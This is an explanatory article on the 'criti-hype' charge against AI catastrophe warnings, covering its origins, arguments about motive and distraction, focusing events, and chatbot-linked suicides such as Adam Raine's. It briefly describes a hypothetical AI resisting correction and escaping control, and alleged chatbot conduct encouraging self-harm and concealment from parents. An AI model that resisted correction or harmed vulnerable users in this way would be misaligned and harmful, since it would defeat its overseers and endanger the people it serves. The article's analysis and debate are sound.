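# Criti-hype: the charge that warnings about AI feed on news events, and its effect on the debate over regulation

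## What the charge of criti-hype says and where it came from

Criti-hype is criticism that accepts inflated claims by a technology's makers and spreads them by turning them into warnings. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in February 2021 in an essay about journalists and academics who write on new technologies. Since 2023, opponents have used the word against people who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They often also accuse these people of using deaths and other news events, drawing attention away from harm already happening, and skewing the debate over regulation.

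The freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026), for example, made the charge in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an October 2026 article for Pull the Plug, a British campaign critical of AI. He told readers not to believe the criti-hype. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, saying he feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and a senior colleague had put the chance of that at 10% over roughly the next ten years. Jones objected that neither man had given evidence and that journalists repeated the number without asking for any. He added that the public might come to suspect the companies of using talk of extinction to mask everyday harms such as copyright theft.

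Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible catastrophe of similar scale. The usual example is a system smarter than its makers that comes to treat people as an obstacle to its goals and gets rid of them. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, a September 2026 article in Big Technology, says many people in Silicon Valley sincerely hold some version of this fear, but calls it speculation for now. Present harms are the damage that critics attribute to AI systems already in use: discrimination, fraud, job loss, privacy violations, and harm to vulnerable users. The writer Cory Doctorow gives the example of a claims-evaluation system that the American health insurer Cigna uses to deny patients' claims, in *The real AI fight*, a November 2023 issue of his newsletter Pluralistic.

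### The 2021 essay

In his essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel defines criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." Doug Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* reproduces the essay's central passage. Vinsel starts with the people he calls boosters, meaning entrepreneurs, startup press offices and, by name, Elon Musk. Boosters promise that AI, self-driving cars, genetic engineering or cryptocurrency will soon transform society. Some critics, Vinsel wrote, behave as if they "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes." They accept that the change will be as fast and as large as boosters promise, but expect it to be a disaster.

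Vinsel was criticizing colleagues as much as reporters. Since at least the 1990s, he wrote, university researchers have won significant grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another, and many of them repeated the industry's most dramatic promises or went even further. A grant to study a product's dangers is easier to get if the product seems likely to change the world, so the critic and the startup both gain from the same forecast. Vinsel had also considered a ruder name, "hype-o-crit", which he said was often more accurate.

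People who use the word "criti-hype" now tend to skip a condition in its definition. A warning counts as criti-hype only if it relies on an inflated picture of the technology. Someone who repeats a company's true statement about a dangerous product is reporting, even if the company finds the publicity useful. So calling a warning criti-hype can't show that the danger is unreal. The accuser has to show that with evidence about the technology before the word applies.

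### How a critic ends up advertising the firm

Doctorow supplied most of the detailed account of the mechanism, which concerns online advertising. Two works particularly irritated him. The first was Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which on his reading describes a "rogue capitalism" that uses machine learning to control people's minds, so that they no longer act as free buyers in a market. In a reply carried by Boing Boing (2020), he argued that Zuboff gives the technology companies far too much credit. The second was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which former technology workers express regret about what they built. He complained in an interview, quoted by the education blog Curmudgucation (2022), that the film takes for granted that "tech did what it claims it did", when the claims might be rubbish.

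Doctorow gave his fullest account in April 2022, after Barack Obama gave a speech at Stanford that blamed "the algorithm" for the spread of conspiracy theories. Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* argues that Google and Facebook depend on advertising and justify their premium prices by telling advertisers that the companies' data and machine learning can change what people do. Doctorow considers the evidence for this thin, noting that when Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online ads, its sales did not drop. In his view, Obama meant to accuse the companies but endorsed their sales pitch when he said the algorithm could radicalize ordinary citizens. Doctorow imagines a company adding "even Obama says so!" to its brochure.

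Doctorow also cites a Facebook experiment on 61 million users, which tested whether the company could get more of them to vote in an American election. About 280,000 extra people voted, which is less than half of one percent of the users involved, or by his reckoning around four people in an average precinct of 1,100 voters. He concludes both that the experiment was unethical and that Facebook is not much good at mind control.

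The second conclusion is easy to forget when people use "criti-hype" as an insult. Doctorow thought the companies did serious damage, by helping people with odious views find one another and by growing into monopolies that corrupt regulators and leave the public with nobody to trust. He objected that critics had chosen the one accusation the companies could tolerate.

The last step in Doctorow's argument is the weakest. He gives evidence that the advertising claims were inflated, but none that any advertiser paid more because a critic had repeated them, and the Obama brochure is an example he made up. His account of how buyers think is plausible and may be right, but it is a separate claim from the one about whether the ads work.

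The charge is also harder to make about AI than about advertising. Ad companies were selling the power their critics feared, influence over behavior, but no AI company sells extinction. The accuser therefore also has to argue that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone must be worth a massive share of society's resources, as Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) does openly. Investors may reason that way, but the advertising case doesn't show whether they do.

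### From advertising to AI

Doctorow applied the term to AI the day after Vinsel's essay appeared. He recommended the essay in Pluralistic's *Criti-Hype*, and his examples included AI scientists who announce that their work will soon cause mass unemployment. He wrote that they seem to confess to a sin while overpromising on their product. He compared this to a humblebrag, since a technologist who confesses to being an evil genius is mainly claiming to be a genius.

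This already stretched Vinsel's meaning in an important way. The critics in the passage Belshaw quotes are outsiders who borrow a company's press release, whereas Doctorow's confessing scientist writes it. By 2026 Jones could define criti-hype as the industry's own "hyperbolic self-criticism", which needs no outside critic.

In February 2023 Yann LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, called Vinsel's essay excellent. He described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and mirrors the hype of its advocates. That is a fair enough paraphrase, but it changes the emphasis. Vinsel complained about exaggerated claims of a technology's power, which lead to exaggerated claims of its danger. Putting "imagined dangers" first lets an executive use the term against his company's critics. The year before, Doctorow had been using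 it against companies including Meta.

Vinsel himself brought the term into the debate about human extinction from AI as a guest on Cyber, a podcast from Vice's technology site Motherboard. The episode's page, Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, describes an artificial general intelligence firing nuclear weapons or turning everybody into paperclips, then adds that people say such things "when they're selling something."

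In his November 2023 piece, Doctorow wrote that "criti-hype and AI were made for each other" and connected the charge to a dispute over priorities. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just lost and regained its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reporters described the episode as a fight between effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement many of whom worry about existential risk, and accelerationists, who want AI built faster. Doctorow considered the two camps nearly the same, since both assumed that adding data and computing power to a program that predicts the next word would eventually produce a superintelligence. He compared this to breeding ever faster horses in the hope of getting a locomotive. Following the writer Molly White, he argued that the people with a distinct position were those who worried about biased algorithms, hidden labor and the rights of artists.

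The Pluralistic article describes the belief that software is about to become self-aware as the "self-serving marketing claim" of AI safety advocates. These are the researchers, campaigners and writers who argue that advanced AI could escape human control or cause catastrophe, and their opponents call them "doomers". The description is questionable because many of these advocates have nothing to sell to companies like Cigna. Their argument also doesn't depend on a machine being self-aware, since it concerns what a system can do and what it aims at. Doctorow treats people who warn about a product as if they were the people who market it, and much later writing does the same.

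In April 2024 Vinsel published advice to scholars on how to choose what to study. The education researcher Neil Selwyn summarized it in *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post that the National Education Policy Center republished. Vinsel observed that academics who deplore injustice keep writing about "barely existing" technologies, because product launches are stimulating and the topic brings citations and book contracts. He told them to begin with people who are suffering now because they lack safe housing, clean water or medicine, and to ask afterwards whether technology plays any part. His model was Julia Ticona's research on workers in insecure jobs, whom she found in phone stores and gas stations and asked to explain how phones fitted into their working lives. Selwyn admits to being tempted, in his own field, to denounce emotion-detecting cameras and brainwave headbands in classrooms without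 checking whether schools use them, and hardly any do.

This rule clearly makes sense for scholars, but it suits governments less well, because a sudden, irreversible harm would get no attention until it was too late. Selwyn grants that watching for future harms has some value, though he doubts that scathing articles keep bad classroom technology from spreading.

### Four claims and three kinds of target

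By the autumn of 2026 "criti-hype" had become shorthand for an accusation with at least four parts. They are easier to judge apart.

1. Inflation: the danger is overstated, because it rests on an exaggerated picture of what AI can do.
2. Exploitation: people who warn about AI use deaths or other news events to gain attention for a larger thesis that the events do not support.
3. Distraction: attention to existential risk reduces the attention, money or law given to present harms.
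4. Consequence: regulation suffers, because lawmakers act on the wrong problem, or act in a way that suits the companies.

Vinsel's definition contains only the inflation claim. Doctorow made the claim about consequences in his attack on Obama, arguing that people who picture technology executives as sorcerers will try to tame them when they should be breaking up their monopolies. The complaint that such warnings are a distraction was familiar by the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk had backed, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and critics told Reuters that its signatories put imagined apocalypses ahead of racist and sexist bias in existing systems. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* took up that criticism and made most of the case against criti-hype without using the word.

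Vinsel's 2021 essay was about inflated claims, and Doctorow, LeCun and Jones also apply his word to statements about how powerful a technology is. Exploiting a tragedy is a separate charge, though accusers often make the two together. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, comes close to combining them when he says that stories of "rogue" AI agents escaping generate press and impress investors, but the events he means are security incidents. Vinsel later told researchers to start with real suffering and products in wide use. If anything, that advice supports writing about a death that follows months of conversation with a chatbot. Writing about such a death becomes a problem only if the writer treats it as proof of something much bigger.

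Some of the four claims could be true and others false. An estimated 10% chance of extinction could be pure guesswork, as Big Technology says, and worry about it could still bring money and laws that protect today's users. The risk could also be real, and attention to it could still crowd out work on discrimination. A campaigner might shamelessly exploit a tragedy to support a sound bill.

The charge is also more plausible against some people than others. Company insiders have the plainest motive, and *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 column in The Straits Times, discusses only them. Its examples include GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI withheld in 2019 as too dangerous and then released anyway, with little result beyond more curiosity about OpenAI. New Lines Magazine traces many of the ideas of outside AI safety advocates to LessWrong, a web forum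 that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and describes a small community there that has spent years on a single obsession. That is a reason to check their arguments, as the article acknowledges, but it does not make them wrong. It also makes a sales motive less likely, since Yudkowsky was worrying about AI long before companies sold chatbots.

Employees who resign in protest fall somewhere between these groups. According to Big Technology, their warnings are terrible marketing for the companies, because they invite hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow, but they promote the employees themselves, who can expect podcast invitations and book deals.

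The complaint against journalists, the narrowest and probably the easiest to prove, is that they repeat a frightening number without asking where it came from. A reporter can be guilty of this even if the number turns out to be right. The linguist Emily Bender made the complaint in 2023 about reporters who relayed Altman's claims. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* repeats it about the coverage of September 2026, in which journalists responded to people from the industry with amazement and put skeptics in a separate sidebar.

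## Whether the arguments behind the charge hold

### The argument from motive

People who make the charge usually start with what the warner stands to gain. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People who warn of an AI catastrophe gain money, attention or influence by doing so.
2. People who gain from a claim will make it whether or not it is true.
3. Their warnings therefore give nobody a reason to believe in the danger.
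4. The danger is therefore unreal, or much smaller than they say.

The last step is a mistake no matter who is speaking. If a warning is worthless as evidence, a listener should return to the view she held before hearing it, and she may have had other grounds for worry. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a genetic fallacy, according to a glossary from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill. The related ad hominem fallacy is criticizing a speaker's character or circumstances instead of trying to disprove the argument. *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies*, a page from a Lander University logic course, adds that such criticism is not always fallacious.

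A speaker's motive matters much less when she gives listeners an argument they can check than when she asks them to trust her. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual case for existential risk in steps. It is hard to specify what we want a machine to do, as King Midas found when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to keep itself running and to gather resources. Such a system would probably resist correction, and if it were far more intelligent than people, it would probably succeed. Anyone can challenge these steps without knowing who proposed them or who paid for the research. The Anthropic employee who put the chance of extinction at 10%, however, didn't explain how he reached that number, so Jones was entitled to ask how he knew and why he was saying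 it.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much a speaker's motive should affect a listener's response to a warning. The listener divides the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real by the chance of hearing it if the danger is not, then multiplies her earlier odds by that ratio. Suppose she starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9 (all the numbers here are invented). A firm that believes talk of catastrophe impresses investors has an 80% chance of issuing a warning whether or not the danger is real. The ratio is 1, so she should stay at 10%. An employee who would lose a large salary by speaking out has a 20% chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 4% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 5, so the odds become 5 to 9, and she should raise her probability to about 36%.

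The firm's self-serving warning leaves her estimate of the danger at 10%. To argue for a lower estimate, a critic would have to show that firms warn more often when there is no danger than when there is.

The employee's sacrifice is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that he is sincere, but he may still be wrong. If people in his office have been frightening one another for years, the chance that he would resign over a danger that doesn't exist might be 15% instead of 4%. His warning would then raise the listener's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to only about 13%. Several resignations from the same office wouldn't add much, since the employees may all have learned their fear from each other.

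How much a company's warning counts as evidence depends on what the firm would say if its product were harmless. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in the tobacco and energy industries typically played risks down. If AI executives have the same habit, a warning from them is surprising and gives some evidence of danger. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, took the opposite view in a 2023 essay for Undark, calling doomsaying "great marketing". Much like Jacobin, he argued that apocalyptic power sounds valuable, but he added that no business or government would want to be left without it. Both accounts are plausible, and a listener who can't choose between them should change her view very little, in either direction, because of a company's statement alone.

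The argument from motive also applies to the people who make it. In *Disaster and Debate*, the philosophers Couto and Kahane examine the complaint that people who start a political debate soon after a tragedy are opportunists. They call the cynical version self-defeating, because those who want to shut the debate down also have something to gain, and once one side alleges bad faith, everyone can. For example, in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker says that technology leaders shouldn't lead public debates on AI ethics, partly because their work gives them a conflict of interest. She then praises a new partnership between her own university and the University of Tsukuba, with investment from Amazon and Nvidia. A cynic could dismiss her argument because of that investment, but this would be a mistake, since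 the accuracy of her examples of discriminatory algorithms doesn't depend on who funds her university.

People's motives are more useful for judging the rules they propose than the dangers they warn about. In *AI Risks* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sort participants in the AI debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors, and tell readers to look at the interests behind each group's language. They suspect that the regulation Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg ask for would be expensive to comply with and would protect the leading companies from start-ups. That is a sensible reason to read a bill's clauses carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI system could escape control.

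### The distraction argument, step by step

Critics who accept that the warners are sincere can still object that their warnings take attention from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of this complaint from the press, including a 2023 editorial in Nature and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and turned them into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
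   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
   - it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
   - it leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

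Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's objections, which are uneven in quality.

The objection about money is fairly convincing. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings had caused the rise. They think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm, and add that investment could also pay for work on current problems. Dramatic warnings could still have had a smaller effect by attracting some investors, but critics who believe this need to produce evidence for it.

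In a one-sentence statement in May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The authors note that executives signed it, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists who don't share their interests. Executives already dominate policy discussions in many industries because they have power and resources. The authors grant that companies pushing for self-regulation may well draw effort away from present harms, but expect companies to do that whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

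Swoboda and colleagues' weakest reply is about how companies frame the discussion. They offer two examples from 2024. Google's chief executive called inaccurate and biased pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the American securities regulator that the company used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks, which suggests that it wanted less talk of any kind of harm. But a company has to respond when its own product embarrasses it, even if it would rather discuss something else, and two examples can't establish what companies usually say. Swoboda and colleagues concede that companies could cause some distraction by talking only about systems that don't exist yet and playing down current harms, but they consider this risky because it would probably make the public more worried about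 AI and lead to more regulation.

Their main example of a politician is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These cases show that lawmakers kept working on present harms, but not whether they would have done more without the talk of extinction.

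The authors also doubt that the four effects would amount to distraction even if all of them were real, because attention to one problem doesn't always come at the expense of another. They admit that "some" distraction is possible. For instance, someone worried about today's systems may want to remove bias and abuse from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing. Overall, the authors call the distraction claims "largely unsupported".

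The verdict seems fair for the argument as written. But the argument is easier to refute than it needs to be, because it depends on four particular effects that must all come from talk of extinction. A critic of such talk needs to show only one way in which it uses up something scarce.

### Limited room on the agenda

Calo makes this simpler case, and it is the best one the critics have. He was answering the Center for AI Safety's statement, and believed that most of its signatories were sincere. He argued that a hypothetical threat requires "far less sacrifice" from a company than an actual one. Fixing biased products or reducing energy use takes staff and money, which shareholders dislike. He noted that the market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many members of their privacy, security and ethics teams. He predicted that action against extinction would consist of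 vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers, and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. Society could in theory attend to both problems, but money and attention are finite, and he thought the signatories had admitted this by using the word "priority".

The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete. The competition takes place in arenas such as the news media, each with a finite "carrying capacity". A newspaper has only so many pages, and a legislative committee only so many days for hearings. Problems also need sustained drama to stay in view. This seems to put AI's present harms at a disadvantage, since a machine that kills everyone is more dramatic than a program that unfairly rejects loan applications.

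The model predicts that problems compete for attention, but not which ones lose. An editor who runs a long article on extinction may drop one about biased hiring software or one about football. If editors and committee chairs give AI as a whole a fixed amount of room, the two kinds of harm compete directly. If fear of extinction persuades them to give AI more room, fraud and discrimination may also get more attention, while some unrelated problem loses it. Hilgartner and Bosk's model allows for such growth, because it includes links between arenas through which attention in one feeds attention in others. Only counts of coverage, money and laws can show which of these things happened.

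Calo's claim about cost depends on what the people giving the warning ask for. Signing a one-sentence statement costs a company almost nothing, but the six-month pause in development that the Future of Life Institute demanded in its letter would cost it a great deal. His argument is therefore strong against executives who endorse the fear and offer white papers, but weak against campaigners who want the companies to stop. The companies' lobbying should show whether they really prefer laws about hypothetical harms.

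The word "distraction" also assumes part of what the critic has to prove, which is that the risk is small. Calo says openly that he considers the risk low, because in 2023 he saw no obvious path from programs that predict the next word to a system that could evade every effort to contain it. If he is wrong about that, attention to extinction may be justified even if it takes attention from other problems. The claim that warnings distract therefore depends heavily on the claim that they inflate the risk. A critic who accepts that the risk is serious can still think it gets too large a share of attention, but must then say what share would be right.

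The opposing view is that attention to one worry increases attention to the other or makes that attention more useful. Swoboda and colleagues argue that the prospect of catastrophe strengthens the case for regulating AI now, and that rules aimed at current harms may also reduce the larger risk. Even Schneier and Sanders, who accuse the doomsayers of hype, write that a civilization should be able to "tackle more than one problem at a time". Survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi support this view for individual readers, but a legislature's time is limited in a way that a person's capacity for worry is not.

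Another argument is that even people who care only about extinction should care about present harms. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which need not destroy humanity itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. War between great powers is the usual example, since it might push governments to use or develop worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI already in use could be a risk factor too, by shifting power and damaging the information people rely on. For example, rivalry over AI between the United States and China may discourage cooperation and safety precautions. Large technology companies can also resist governments that try to regulate them. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news,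 Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

This is a hypothesis about causes, and the paper doesn't measure how much any of them adds to the risk. It fits disinformation and corporate power well, but it is hard to see how infringing an artist's copyright makes extinction more likely. Action on harms like that has to be justified by the people they hurt now, and most critics of existential-risk talk would say it should be anyway.

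### Why problems reach lawmakers through disasters

If attention is scarce, campaigners need something to capture it, very often a disaster. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as separate streams of problems, proposed solutions and politics (elections, interest groups and the national mood). Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a situation enters the problem stream when policymakers recognize that they need to deal with it, sometimes because of a major event. When the streams join, advocates get a brief chance to push their proposal onto the agenda. Statistics alone often fail to create that chance. Kingdon wrote that problems "need a little push", which a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience can supply (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021).

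Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, found Kingdon's notion of a focusing event too vague to study, and in 1997 he defined it more precisely. A potential focusing event, as he defines it, is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals possible future harm, that is concentrated on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

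Lawmakers can learn from a small disaster before a worse one happens, and a near miss at a chemical plant is a good reason to discuss explosions. A campaigner accused of exploiting an event to warn of greater future harm is doing what campaigners in every field do. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated their field. Interest groups often tried to expand the issue afterwards, or to contain it. For a company whose product was involved, accusing its critics of exploitation would be one way to contain it. In *Crisis exploitation*, the political scientists Boin, 'T Hart and McConnell use the word "exploitation" for what both governments and their critics do when they try to escape blame and advance policies they already favored.

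Events don't reliably produce good law, or any law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But school shootings in the United States seldom change policy despite the enormous attention they attract, as DeLeo and colleagues note, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. The opportunity for new law comes more often from accumulated experience of similar events than from a single event, and it ends once the public and the media lose interest. Some of the laws that pass only give existing institutions more money. Birkland (2018) also warns against assuming that an event shows lawmakers the "real" problem, since it certainly gives advocates more effective rhetoric for the policies they want.

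Both sides of the AI dispute have trouble when political attention depends on news events. Algorithmic discrimination usually builds up through many small decisions and appears in statistics, so it rarely produces a single event that everyone hears about. Extinction could not prompt regulation, because no legislature would be left to respond. AI safety advocates who want attention therefore have to use smaller events, such as security breaches or the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT. They will almost inevitably be accused of exploiting these events, and sometimes the accusation will be right.

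### When using an event becomes exploitation

After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the journalist Frank Bruni complained that the massacre had become "a megaphone to be used for whatever you yearned to shout". Couto and Kahane, who quote him, distinguish two objections in his complaint. The first is that debate has come too soon. The second, which they think is often legitimate, is that the event has nothing to do with the cause being promoted.

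They mostly reject the objection that it is too early to debate right after an event. People do need some basic facts first, since a killer assumed to be a terrorist may turn out to be mentally ill. But people can start a debate early without rushing to finish it, and evidence and public interest are often easiest to find in the first weeks. The dead might be owed a day or so of silence, as on a national memorial day, but people who say it is too early rarely ask for only a day. Lawmakers soon lose interest, so a long delay would usually favor those who want no change.

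Four questions do a better job than the calendar of separating fair use from exploitation:

1. Relevance: does the event make the larger claim more likely to be true?
2. Accuracy: does the speaker describe the causes of the event correctly, including what nobody knows yet?
3. Consent: do the people most affected agree to this use of their loss?
4. Remedy: would the proposed law have prevented the event or made it less harmful?

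As in the example about warnings, an event supports a thesis to the extent that it would be more likely if the thesis were true than if it were false. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, against its maker's instructions. That is some evidence that companies can't reliably control what their products do, which is one step in the argument for existential risk. It is hardly any evidence for the remaining steps, such as the claim that a future system would gather resources and resist correction. A campaigner can fairly cite the case in support of the first step, but would need separate evidence for the rest to present it as the beginning of a machine takeover.

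Accuracy is the most essential of the four questions, because a false account of the causes undermines the answers to the others. It also matters in practice because, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, the way people describe a problem after a disaster narrows the solutions that lawmakers consider. A speaker who acknowledges that a suicide usually has several causes, and that a lawsuit contains one side's allegations, loses some persuasive force but may still have a good case for a safeguard.

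Consent has more to do with respect than with truth. Couto and Kahane take seriously the worry that a speaker may treat a dead person as a mere example, or even take some satisfaction in being proved right. They reply that tying a death to a larger injustice can make the death matter more, and that those closest to the victims sometimes want the connection drawn. In a blog post about their paper, they describe a rally after a school shooting where students demanded a change in policy and a teacher told the crowd, "Now is the time!" Arc Digital's *The Tragedy of Activism* observes that people who turn victims into martyrs rarely ask whether the victims would have wanted it. The dead can't answer, and relatives may disagree with each other, so consent can't be an absolute requirement. But a campaigner who puts a named child on a placard against the parents' wishes needs a much better reason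 than the picture's effectiveness.

Consent doesn't make an argument sound, either. An opinion piece from the Hoover Institution criticizes Gabrielle Giffords, the former congresswoman who survived a shot to the head, for invoking her injury when the Senate failed to pass the gun-control bill she favored. It calls this an appeal to pity and repeats another writer's remark that being shot gives a person no special authority on public policy. The criticism is harsh and overlooks what victims may know about how an institution failed them, but it is right that her suffering couldn't show whether the bill would work.

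The last question, about the remedy, is probably the most useful of the four for a lawmaker. The Oil Pollution Act changed how the country prevented and responded to oil spills, so its supporters could fairly cite the Exxon Valdez. The connection is similarly direct when a campaigner cites a teenager's death in support of crisis referrals or limits on chatbots for minors. It is much looser if he cites the death in support of a ban on training more powerful models, because the chatbot involved would still be on sale. He may have good reasons for the ban, and Birkland's definition allows for learning about future harms from present ones. But he should tell his audience plainly that the ban addresses a different danger and would not have prevented this death.

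## Chatbot-linked deaths used as evidence for larger warnings

Three suicides come up often in arguments about where AI is heading: those of a Belgian man in 2023, Sewell Setzer III in Florida in 2024 and Adam Raine in California in 2025. Each had talked to a chatbot for weeks or months. People have cited their deaths as evidence that chatbots are incompetent, that chatbots are astonishingly powerful, and that nobody will be able to control future systems. These are broad conclusions to draw from three cases, especially since much of what the public knows about the two American ones comes from lawsuits that no jury has decided.

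### The Belgian case

In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, recalls predicting that 2023 would bring the first death linked to a chatbot, perhaps by suicide. He wrote the forecast in August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and WIRED published it that December.

The Belgian man's death became news a few months later, and in April 2023 Marcus published a post answering questions about it. The man, known publicly as Pierre, had spent six weeks in intense exchanges with a chatbot called Eliza. It ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model, so the headlines that blamed ChatGPT were wrong. Marcus had the last conversation translated from French. In it, the bot asked Pierre about his wish to die but never urged him to get help. Marcus thought no competent therapist would have handled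 the conversation that way.

Nobody knows whether Pierre would have lived without Eliza. His widow was convinced that he would have, and the clinician in the case thought the bot was partly responsible. Marcus was more cautious than either, writing that Pierre was clearly already vulnerable, that such events usually have several causes, and that the bot was certainly not wholly to blame. He mentions no lawsuit. A Belgian government minister called the case a serious precedent.

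Pierre had raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence. Marcus complained that media coverage had made chatbots sound cleverer and friendlier than they were. An inflated picture of AI may itself have contributed to Pierre's death.

### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell was 14 when he died in February 2024. For months he had used Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots (chatbots designed or used for ongoing emotional or social conversation). He was most attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the messages are public, but there is a dispute over what they meant and how they affected him.

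His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that they had marketed to children a product they knew was dangerous. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* also reports her claim that Sewell had a months-long emotional and sexual relationship with the bot. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including the wrongful death claim. The ruling means only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a legal wrong.

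The companies then settled. The court dismissed the suit in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties kept the terms private, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. In July 2026 a Character.AI spokesperson described a "comprehensive settlement of all claims" by families, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). So a court will probably never decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

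### Adam Raine

Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. Over the following months he told it about his mental health and then about thoughts of suicide. He died in April 2025, aged 16. That August his parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, helped him write a note and advised him to keep an earlier attempt from them. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content.

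The Raines rely partly on strict products liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denies liability. In its answer to the lawsuit, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

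The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026), in its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, joined it with eleven other suits against OpenAI over the Raines' objection and paused them all until a judge could take charge of the group. Tech Justice Law, one of the organizations representing the family, reports in its *Case Update* that the state's Judicial Council has since sent the group to San Francisco. Another family's claim over the same model, GPT-4o, joined the group in late October, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. No ruling has been reported on whether ChatGPT helped cause Adam's death.

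States as well as bereaved families are suing OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026. Many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers and social media.

### What the conversations can show about cause

A death soon after heavy use of a chatbot is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the Superior Court of California to combine the cases, they said ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. At a suicide rate of ten per 100,000 people a year, a round figure that is low for the United States, about 6,800 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. This also makes Marcus's prediction somewhat less surprising,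 because once enough people used chatbots, somebody was bound to die after using one. Any evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death has to come mainly from what it wrote.

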